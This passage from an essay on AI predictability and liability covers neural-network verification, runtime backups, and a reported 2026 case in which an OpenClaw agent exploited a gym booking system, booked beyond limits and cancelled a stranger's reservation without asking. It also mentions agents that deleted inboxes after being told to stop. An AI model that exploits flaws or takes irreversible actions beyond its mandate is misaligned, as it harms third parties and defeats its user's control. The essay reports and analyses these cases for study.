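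Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the whole loop, in which the networks give an advisory, the aircraft move for a second, and the networks give another. They started from every possible near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 m) apart horizontally and not separated in height. They then worked backwards one second at a time through the situations that could have led there, until there were none left or they reached the start of an encounter. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles before feeding them to the networks.

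The analysis favored the controller by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, the program usually found a near collision within a minute. The original networks, without the rounding, also produced near collisions from the same starting points. Some involved a slow drone that could not get out of the way of a fast intruder. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

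Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (305 to 366 m/s). The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. With the original networks, they found another near collision at 964 feet a second.

Random testing could easily miss such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, about one in 21 million resulted in a near collision. The networks can therefore be about as safe as the table on average and still cause a collision that would not have happened without them.

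A user of such a drone could not have predicted that it would turn back into another aircraft's path, but its maker could have discovered the danger with about a minute of computing. If a company sold a drone with these networks today and it crashed this way, the company could hardly call the crash unforeseeable, even though nobody can interpret the networks' weights. How much the maker of a learned controller this size can foresee depends largely on which analyses it chooses to run.

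### A simple controller as a backup

Engineers can also limit a learned controller without analysing it, by adding a simple backup controller and a monitor. The learned controller acts as long as the backup could still keep the system safe. When the monitor calculates that the backup will soon be unable to do so, the backup takes over. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the backup does nothing but brake at 5 m/s². The backup needs

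20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². In the tenth of a second before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup if the wall is less than about 43.3 metres away. The car will then stop in time whatever the learned controller was about to do. The engineer has to prove things only about the brakes, the monitor and the arithmetic, all of which are simple.

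The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, although the controller it overrides is a human pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The system's designers had to work out when it would be too late to recover, but they did not have to predict what a pilot would do.

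A backup interferes with normal operation if it takes over early and has no margin for error if it takes over late. It also depends on its sensors, as MCAS on the 737 MAX did. An engineer who adds a backup has to ask what it will do when a sensor fails and whether the person in charge can overrule it.

### What engineers can verify in 2026

Proof methods have improved greatly since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, where the organisers run every program on similarly priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen programs entered and that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373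 problems in the main track, each by proof or counterexample.

The ACAS Xu problems are now among the easier ones to verify. Three programs settled all 186, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. A manufacturer could therefore repeat all these checks after every software update, which matters because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to a different set.

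What a program can prove depends on the size of the network and on how large a region of inputs the property covers:

| Network | Size | What the property covers | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 weights | Every state within set bounds | All 12 settled |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights | Large regions of encounters | All 186 settled |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | Small changes to given images | 36 of 45 settled, all with counterexamples |
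| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million weights | Small changes to given images | All 18 proved |

Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 programs as giving at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN gave only one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The organisers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that others can check.

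### Why cameras are harder

The image properties for VGGNet-16 are much weaker than the properties for ACAS Xu, so the VGGNet-16 result is not strong evidence that engineers could soon verify a system that drives by camera. A typical image property requires the network to keep its correct classification of a single photograph if each pixel changes by a tiny amount. A proof of this covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph. If it shows a pedestrian, the proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one a step further into the road.

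An engineer would like to prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is straight ahead" is easy to state, because one input is the intruder's direction and the engineer only has to require a value close to zero. A camera supplies millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. A definition would have to include people in wheelchairs, children half hidden by parked cars and someone carrying a large box, but exclude a person on a poster. Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write that rule. A faster verification program would not help, because it would still have no property to check.

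One partial solution is to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems about a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers attached a second network that produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the error in its heading, and two that vary the surroundings. They can then state properties in terms of the aircraft's position, and several programs settled all 60 problems. But the results apply only to images the second network can produce, and a real taxiway in rain may not look like any of them.

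A backup controller has the same difficulty. The monitor in the braking example needs to measure the distance to the wall. If the obstacle is a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same cameras as the learned controller, both may fail to detect her. Radar or laser sensors can help, since they measure distance without recognising what is there, but the monitor must still distinguish obstacles from harmless objects. This problem led makers of adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary echoes.

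### A limit is less than a prediction

Even with a complete proof, a user may not be able to predict what her aircraft will do. In the tiny network, she would know that y is at most 0.5, but not whether it will be 0.1 or 0.4. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, so the drone's operator knows that it will receive a turning advisory, but not whether it will turn left or right. In Bellot and colleagues' terms, the system is only weakly predictable in this case. Some other properties rule out more. Property 5 leaves only "strong right", so anyone who knows that the encounter falls within its limits can predict the advisory exactly. But most encounters fall outside the narrow regions where a proof leaves only one possible advisory.

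A user may need to know only a system's limits. If an operator knows that her drone has a proven backup and can't leave a certain area, she doesn't have to predict its next turn, because she can keep people out of that area. If she lets people in and the drone hits someone, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't expect that turn.

The operator's position is different if the proof's assumptions fail. Bak and Tran's proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, and the braking example assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s². An operator who has heard only that the system is "proved safe" may not know these conditions, and so cannot tell when the proof no longer applies. The maker knows them because it needed them for the proof. So, like the maker of an adaptive cruise control, it should make sure users know these limits and, where it can, build the system to detect when an assumption has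 failed and warn them in time to act.

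## The AI agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking

ACAS Xu can give only five advisories, so a drone's operator knows the possibilities even if she cannot predict which one it will give. The user of an AI agent has no such list of possible actions. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man had asked an agent to book him into a gym class, and that the agent had gone on to remove a stranger from a waiting list. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, but the case illustrates how hard it is to predict a system that chooses how to carry out a task.

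### A goal instead of a setting

NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot And Removes User* explains that an AI agent is a chatbot with tools for using the internet, email or a credit card. It can carry out tasks with many steps. The user states a goal in ordinary words. A program sends the goal and a list of tools to a language model, which outputs the next step, such as opening a web page or submitting a form. The program carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

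This is a feedback loop, like cruise control, but cruise control adjusts only one force to reach one target speed. An agent with 30 tools and ten steps has 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The user can dismiss nearly all of them as senseless, but she cannot list the sensible ones, because some depend on what the agent finds, such as a weakness in a website. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adds that the user cannot see which tools the agent is calling, and that the relevant tools can change during a task.

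A driver using FSD may not know when it will turn the wheel, but she knows it can do little besides steer, accelerate and brake. An AI agent can do something its user did not know was possible. The user can hardly rule out an action she has not thought of, so weak predictability, in Bellot and colleagues' sense, is little help to her.

### What the agent did

OpenClaw, released at the start of 2026, is an open-source program that anyone can install to run such an agent. The user, Andrew, had connected it to Anthropic's Claude, and Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Men's Fitness describes Andrew as head of AI at an Australian technology company. The gym was in Melbourne, according to the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026).

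He first asked the agent for a place in one of the gym's popular morning classes. He did not tell it to follow the gym's rules or to leave other members alone, presumably because nobody would need to tell a human assistant that. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent reported a few minutes later that it had found a way to book him in several weeks ahead, far earlier than the gym allowed. Accounts differ on whether it had already done so. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says the agent had secured the places, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says it offered him the option.

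Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, that the cancellation "actually went through", and that Andrew was now third. He told the agent to undo the change. It apologized and said it could not restore the other person, who would have to rejoin the list. He then had it draft an email reporting the flaw to the software company. IBTimes UK notes that nothing suggests anyone told the other member what had happened.

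ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. That description fits the early bookings well but the cancellation less well, because Andrew had only asked whether a move was possible, and the agent found out by cancelling someone else's reservation.

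### Did the first report put Andrew on notice?

Andrew did not know about the flaw when he made his first request, so he could not have foreseen exactly what the agent would do, but he could have foreseen that it might do something he had not asked for. The Indian Express notes that OpenClaw users had reported agents deleting entire codebases and emails from their inboxes. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. As a head of AI, Andrew had probably heard such stories, but he could not have learned from them how often agents misbehave, because people rarely report the tasks that go well.

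Those agents had also damaged their own users' property. Andrew's agent found a hole in another company's software and used it against a third person, which is a narrower and less familiar kind of action. The question is whether he had to foresee that kind of action, or only that his agent might overstep somehow. Philosophers disagree about much the same question in the case of John and the treadmill.

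His second request is harder to excuse. By then he had received a message that his agent had found a way round the gym's limits. A waiting list also differs from a timetable, because nobody moves from fourth to first unless the three people ahead leave or drop back. Anyone who asks such an agent to find a way up the list should expect that it may try to move other members down or off it.

Andrew had asked a question and could reasonably have expected an answer before the agent did anything. If Tom's Hardware's account is right, his experience supported that expectation, because the first time the agent had described the loophole and left the choice to him. If IBTimes UK's account is right, the agent had acted that time before telling him, which was a much plainer warning. Either way, he could have asked it to list the options and change nothing. The case of the researcher's inbox shows that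 such an instruction may not work, but leaving it out was still a small lapse.

Andrew had less chance to intervene than any of the drivers. He had nothing like Packin's speedometer to watch, and he learned of the cancellation only after the agent had made it. It could not be undone, so his only chance to prevent it was before he sent the request.

Andrew also has a better defence under criminal law than Packin had under traffic law. IBTimes UK lists three Australian computer offences that cover this kind of conduct, and all three require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew did not know about the cancellation until afterwards. His defence would be weaker for the early bookings if he kept any of them after reading the first message. Nobody has reported any charges.

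The press mostly blamed the agent. Several headlines accused it of hacking, and Tom's Hardware called it "rogue". Andrew said he didn't beat himself up about the incident but took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly (Engadget, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). In the car crashes, by contrast, the public and the prosecutors focused on the person at the wheel. But the gym incident did much less harm, and nobody had given Andrew the job of supervising each step.

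### What the makers and the booking company could expect

The company behind the booking software could have prevented the harm most simply, with a written rule that members may cancel only their own reservations. That rule would have stopped this cancellation whatever the agent did. The company could have foreseen, without knowing anything about language models, that one person might cancel another's place if there were no such rule. It told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters.

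The company has a weak excuse for leaving out a basic permission check, because a malicious gym member could have used the same flaw. It might reply that few members would ever have found it. According to IBTimes UK, the website showed members the booking limits but the system underneath did not enforce them, which may have worked tolerably well while members used only the website. A small software company could also fairly say that it had not expected a customer's booking assistant to search for loopholes automatically. ASD now advises online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale", but it published this advice the day after the story broke.

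OpenClaw's developers could foresee unwanted deletions because their own users had reported them. The chipmaker Nvidia had also released a toolkit, NemoClaw, for installing OpenClaw with some security controls. It was harder for the developers to foresee how often such failures would happen, because the developers of an open-source program may have no record of what it does on other people's computers, unlike Tesla, which collects data from its cars.

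In April, Anthropic changed its policy to stop subscribers from connecting Claude directly to OpenClaw, so it knew that people used the two together. The Indian Express suggests that Andrew probably used another permitted route. Anthropic did not know about this gym's software and could not have predicted the cancellation. But it could build imitation booking sites with similar flaws, run the model on them thousands of times, and count how often the model used a flaw against somebody. Like the maker of a small collision-avoidance network, the maker of a language model can learn a good deal about its failures before selling it, although these tests measure the failure rate only on the imitation sites and guarantee nothing about others. Anthropic did not respond to Engadget's request for comment.

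### How well people predict language models

A user who cannot run thousands of tests has to generalise from the few answers she has seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. They trained a small language model to imitate the revisions and compared its predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight larger models.

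GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who delegates a task only if she is 99% sure of success, but its score was only slightly below the best (0.379 against 0.392).

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user sees the first model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, but assumes the second is good at all mathematics and gives it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. The first model gets 100% right and the second gets 67%, although the second can answer everything the first can.

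Real models had gaps like this. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found that they made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped somewhat in predicting the mistakes. But the models failed on some very easy questions, and newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided answering. People who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones.

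Those models are now old, and the best current ones rarely fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. Each of the five could solve every group at least some of the time, so users could not have inferred from one success that the model would succeed again.

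Much of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and twenty in a row about 54% of the time. This is only a rough guide to long tasks, because an agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues tested single answers, not agents. They also built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday questions should produce fewer failures.

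Users need to predict what an agent is willing to do, as well as whether it will do it correctly. Andrew's agent was competent, but what it was willing to do was surprising. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted which traits, such as empathy, it would show. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits but were significantly off for 11 of 15. They tended to expect more of the good traits and less of the bad ones than the chatbot showed. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes newcomers who hesitated to send an agent any request because they did not know what it would set off, a problem the study calls "prompt gambling". Some tried to keep control by asking for only the first step, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

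As in Popowski and colleagues' experiments, people may mispredict the system because it does not apply ideas as a person would. A language model writes like a person, so users may expect it to follow a person's unspoken rules, such as not removing somebody else from a queue to move up it.

Asking the agent beforehand is not a reliable safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. An agent might also say that it would never cancel a stranger's booking and then cancel one. *SEAM* (2026) reports that agents refused to cause a harm when someone described it to them, but caused the same harm when the evidence was only on the screen. In one set of tests, a DeepSeek model always received the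 page with the decisive fact before acting, and still went ahead in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Users can restrict an agent without being able to predict what it will do, much as an engineer can add a backup controller to a system nobody can analyse. If Andrew's agent had been unable to cancel anything, the stranger would have kept her place, and Andrew would have had to cancel his own classes by hand. If it had been able to use only the website's buttons, it would probably have faced the same limits as a human member, though it might have worked more slowly. Under the strictest arrangement, the agent only looks up classes and the user makes the booking, which leaves him with much of the chore he wanted to avoid.

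ASD recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, without broad access, and having a person review and approve their actions. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have helped Andrew much, because booking a gym class already seems very low-risk. The benefit of restricting access is also limited, because Andrew's agent did the damage in the booking system, which it needed to reach to do its job. Software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace and still did more than their users intended.

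People approve many such actions even when an approval step is meant to catch them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a language model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

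The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included. They also let through more unrequested actions, about 60%, compared with roughly 40% when people judged each action and 46% when a model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

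One cause is fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the reports, including a few of those 80, the prompts did not make the consequences clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person is asked to approve may not contain the information he needs. If Andrew had received a prompt asking only whether to cancel a reservation, he might have assumed the reservation was his own.

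Asking only before irreversible steps would reduce the fatigue, but this requires a way to recognise those steps. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences. On 100 tools it had not seen, its full set of action labels matched human reviewers' labels for 69%, and its main action matched for 90%. The program reads a tool's description, not the details of each use, so it could identify a tool that cancels reservations but not whose reservation the agent was about to cancel.

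Even a few prompts may use up the time an agent saves on a small errand. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI help, but the tasks took 86 seconds, only slightly less than the 94 they took without it. A user has good reason to accept the delay when a mistake would harm someone else, as one did in Melbourne.

Approval can also change who gets the blame without changing what happens. If Andrew had clicked "yes" on an unclear prompt, the stranger would still have lost her place, but the record would show that he had authorised the cancellation. People would probably blame him more because he could have prevented the harm, as with the unused manual mode in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments. That would be fair if the prompt had shown whose booking the agent was about to cancel, but otherwise he could have foreseen little more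 than he could without a prompt.

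## The argument that nobody can be blamed, and the replies

When the agent cancelled a stranger's place at the gym, its user, the model's maker and the developers of OpenClaw could each say they had not known it would do that. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn, such excuses can all be valid at once, so that nobody is responsible for the harm. Philosophers have replied in several ways. Lawyers have much the same dispute about negligence, where a defendant's liability can depend on how generally the court describes the harm he failed to foresee.

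### Matthias's argument

Matthias compares learning machines with ordinary tools such as a candle. Nearly everyone knows how to use a candle and what it may do. If a man uses one in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode and the man could not control one that did. Matthias thinks an operating manual provides the same kind of knowledge for a more complicated machine. It specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility from the maker to the user.

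His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has control over what happens.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Its user cannot do so either, and often nobody can supervise it, because it works too fast or knows more than the people around it.
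4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.
5. Society must either give up these machines or accept harm that nobody answers for.
6. Giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, runs into a small child and injures him. The maker can reply that the machine learned this behaviour after the sale, and that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The maker may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best performance, but Matthias says this figure does not help to decide who is responsible, because it does not guarantee how any one lift will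 perform.

Like Scherer's argument, the claim about makers is convincing only for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. It applies less well to Tesla's driving software, which changes through updates, or to the collision-avoidance networks for drones, which have fixed weights. Matthias also points out that nobody can read a neural network's knowledge from its weights, but he accepts that people can test its behaviour. Bak and Tran found near collisions that way within about a minute. Users can also be unable to predict a system that does not learn, as when the pilots of the 737 MAX could not foresee what a short written rule would do.

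### Blame for releasing or using the machine

One reply is that people are to blame for the earlier decision to release or use something they could not predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) makes this argument about the developers of AI agents, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes a similar one about the people who use them. Herbosch argues that if nobody can supervise an agent's individual actions, the question becomes whether it was reasonable to choose that agent and keep relying on it. The Kansas judges used a similar argument about delegation against Baker, but they never asked whether it was reasonable for him to switch on his cruise control.

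This reply avoids Zimmerman's problem about John, who threw away the instruction booklet without realising that he was doing wrong. A company that releases a learned controller usually knows at the time that it cannot predict everything the controller will do, so its critics do not have to look for an earlier lapse.

But releasing an unpredictable machine may be a good decision. Suppose a maker tests a robot thoroughly, the robot injures far fewer people than the machine it replaces, and it then hurts a child in a way that nobody expected. It would be unfair to blame the maker for releasing it. The injury seems to be an ordinary accident, like a rare reaction to a medicine that a doctor was right to prescribe. People have always suffered harm that was nobody's fault, so the fact that nobody is to blame does not by itself show that learning machines create a new problem.

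Matthias could answer that these machines may turn some wrongs into accidents. A patient can blame a pathologist who carelessly misreads a slide, but may have nobody to blame if a well-tested diagnostic program makes the same error. This is a real change, though the patient may still prefer the program if it makes fewer errors.

Negligence often means blaming someone for an injury because of an earlier decision, so it is not odd to blame a maker for a decision it made years before. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other hits a parked car, killing two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers, although one did far more harm. Similarly, two companies that release equally badly tested robots are equally careless, even if only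 one of the robots hurts anybody.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Another reply is that Matthias asks for too much knowledge. Herbosch argues that negligence requires a person to have been able to foresee only the category of harm, and that this is usually easy with today's AI. For example, a diagnostic program may misread a scan, or a self-driving car may hit something. According to Abungu, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would likewise hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

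Matthias's own example supports this reply. He holds a man whose candle burns down his house fully responsible, without asking whether the man foresaw how the fire would start. The man may not have expected, say, a draught to blow a curtain into the flame, but he knew that candles start fires. If that knowledge is enough to make him responsible, it should be enough for the maker of a robot pet to know that a robot running around a flat may knock over a child. It is hard to see why the maker should also have to foresee the gallop.

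The comparison is limited because the man with the candle also knew how to avoid the danger, by keeping the candle away from the curtains. The owner of a learning lift may know that it will sometimes leave somebody waiting, but this does not tell him what he could usefully do on a particular morning. Knowing the kind of harm supports blame only when it gives the person a reason to take some precaution and he fails to take it.

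Herbosch accepts that his reply may weaken as agents become able to do more kinds of tasks. A car's mistakes fall into a few familiar categories, while an agent with a web browser may cause a kind of harm its user has never considered. The user could still foresee that the agent might do something they did not ask for. But if such a broad category counts, almost any harm is foreseeable, and almost nobody can be excused for failing to foresee it.

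### Accepting responsibility in advance

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high enough rank accept responsibility for a military robot's actions before it goes into battle. Other jobs carry similar responsibility. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and a government minister may resign over a mistake by officials she has never met.

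This arrangement gives victims somebody who owes them an answer, and it may make the person who signs more careful about agreeing to use the machine. But agreeing to answer for harm is different from being at fault for it. An officer who took every precaution may owe the victims an explanation, an apology and compensation, and perhaps he should lose his post, but it is much harder to see why he would deserve punishment.

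A company may also abuse this arrangement by persuading its least powerful employee or customer to accept the responsibility. Rafaela Vasquez took a job that made her responsible for Uber's test car, while Uber's engineers decided how the car would respond to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Accepting responsibility in advance is fairest when the person who accepts it can also restrict or stop the machine. If they can't, the contract creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

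### Compensation without blame

One can also accept that the gap exists but deny that it does much damage. An example from Matthias gives this view some support. He imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because the radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, he says, so society shares the cost, for example through insurance or taxation. Similarly, if a robot hurts a child, an insurer can pay for the treatment even if nobody deserves blame.

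John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argues that a gap is sometimes welcome, because some choices are bad whichever option a person takes, and letting a machine choose spares people the burden of answering for them.

Victims often want more than money, though. The families of those who died in the 737 MAX crashes kept fighting in court for a prosecution after Boeing had agreed to pay compensation. This was not a responsibility gap, because they had a company to blame, but it shows that payment is not always enough. In an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher himself warned that people will look for somebody to punish even when nobody deserves it. His worry is reasonable, since Beckers and colleagues found that people put most of the responsibility on a driver who had been paying attention and had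 almost no time to react.

Compensation without blame can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If a public fund pays for every injury, a maker saves money by testing less. An insurer can correct this by charging careless makers more, but it has to judge how careful each maker has been, which requires much of the same evidence as a dispute about fault.

### Narrow and broad descriptions in negligence law

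In an American negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he failed to meet it, and that his failure caused her injury. The injury must also not be too remote a result of the failure, a requirement called proximate cause. Abungu explains that foreseeability can matter to the duty, the failure and proximate cause. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest.

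A defendant's liability can depend on who or what a court expects them to foresee. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to a person standing where she was. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought people owe a duty of care to everyone, and would have let the jury decide whether her injury was too remote.

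In cases involving AI agents, Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to stress the unusual chain of events that led to the harm. The reports of Teslas that stopped at a red light and then set off again illustrate why this matters. Suppose one of them injures a driver on the crossing road, who sues both the Tesla's supervising driver and the company.

| What the defendant had to foresee | The supervising driver | Tesla |
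|---|---|---|
| The car would stop at this light and set off before it turned green | Not on a first visit | Perhaps, if it already had reports from the junction |
| Cars using the system sometimes set off on red | Only if she had heard of such cases | Yes, once several drivers had reported it |
| The system would make some mistake and hurt somebody | Yes | Yes |

Every row describes the same crash. Both defendants may escape liability under the narrowest description, but neither can say that the harm was unforeseeable under the broadest.

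A sensible way to choose a description is to ask how much the defendant had to know to take the right precaution. If the supervising driver was reading a message, it is fair to judge her by the broadest description, that the car makes mistakes, because knowing that was reason enough to watch the road. If she was watching and had two seconds to react, she had already taken that precaution, so a jury could accept that the harm was foreseeable and still find that she had taken reasonable care. Tesla's engineers need more detail, because knowing that the system may make a mistake is not enough to work out what to change. A series of reports about cars setting off on red gives them something specific to test and correct.

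A broad description therefore does not make a defendant liable automatically. It moves the argument from what he could foresee to what he should have done, and for that question American courts have a rough formula, which takes its name from Judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose a software change would cost $2 million and prevent ten crashes with an average loss of $500,000. The expected saving is $5 million, so a maker that leaves out the change is negligent by this test. Herbosch applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The calculation requires only frequencies, which Matthias thought were no help in deciding who is responsible. The maker's record for all its lifts may show that it should have improved them, even though the record cannot show why one executive missed his meeting.

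### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that developers should not be able to use an agent's unpredictability as a defence, because it results from choices they made. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. A coffee machine's designer specifies that beans and water go in and coffee comes out, without considering where the beans come from. Similarly, developers who train an agent with rewards specify what counts as success and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. They do so because large networks are more accurate than methods people can follow, such as decision trees, which work through a series of simple questions. By choosing large networks, developers give up the ability to say what the agent will do in every situation.

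Abungu illustrates the legal problem by describing a hospital where an agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an interaction between the agent and the hospital's data that no reasonable company could have anticipated. In states such as New York, where judges look closely at the particular facts before recognising a duty, this argument might end the case before it reached a jury.

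Abungu proposes that judges use a broader description when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. They would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from misuse of the agent, a malfunction, or "misalignment", meaning that the agent pursued something its developers did not intend. The patient's family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful or that the death was too remote a result of anything it had done wrong.

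Abungu considers the objection that AI companies already spend heavily on making their models easier to understand, and replies that they still put performance first. A more serious difficulty is that some developers have no predictable alternative. A bank might be able to judge loan applications with a decision tree, but nobody can write a rule that recognises every pedestrian in a camera image. A company that wants to make a car that drives by camera must either use a controller it cannot fully predict or not make the car. If it does make the car, it still chooses how long to test the controller, where customers may use it and whether to add a backup, and Abungu's argument is more convincing about those choices.

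The argument also does not show that developers can foresee these injuries. At most, it shows that their failure to foresee them is a poor excuse. If judges call every injury from an agent foreseeable for this reason, they are deciding who should bear the risk, and it would be clearer to say so.

### Why makers may prefer not to know

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) worries that companies that build AI systems will not look for dangers they could find. Ordinary users are poor at foreseeing what an AI system will do, partly because they expect something that writes like a person to behave like one. The companies have the time, computers and expertise to discover much more, but Rane argues that they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or to publish what they find. If a company's liability depends on what it foresaw, a test that reveals a danger also produces evidence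 against the company.

Negligence law partly removes this incentive, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have found out. But the injured person has to show what better testing would have revealed, and she may have no access to the system or its records. Rane therefore wants regulators to require testing and publication before a system reaches consumers. Courts would presume that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. A company could overcome the presumption by publishing full analyses of its system's behaviour and showing that independent testers had examined the system in realistic use.

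These proposals would give makers a reason to look for faults, as long as courts did not punish a company just for finding one. A company that finds a fault, warns its customers and corrects it has behaved better than one that never ran the test. If both face the same damages after a crash, the second may have saved money by not testing.

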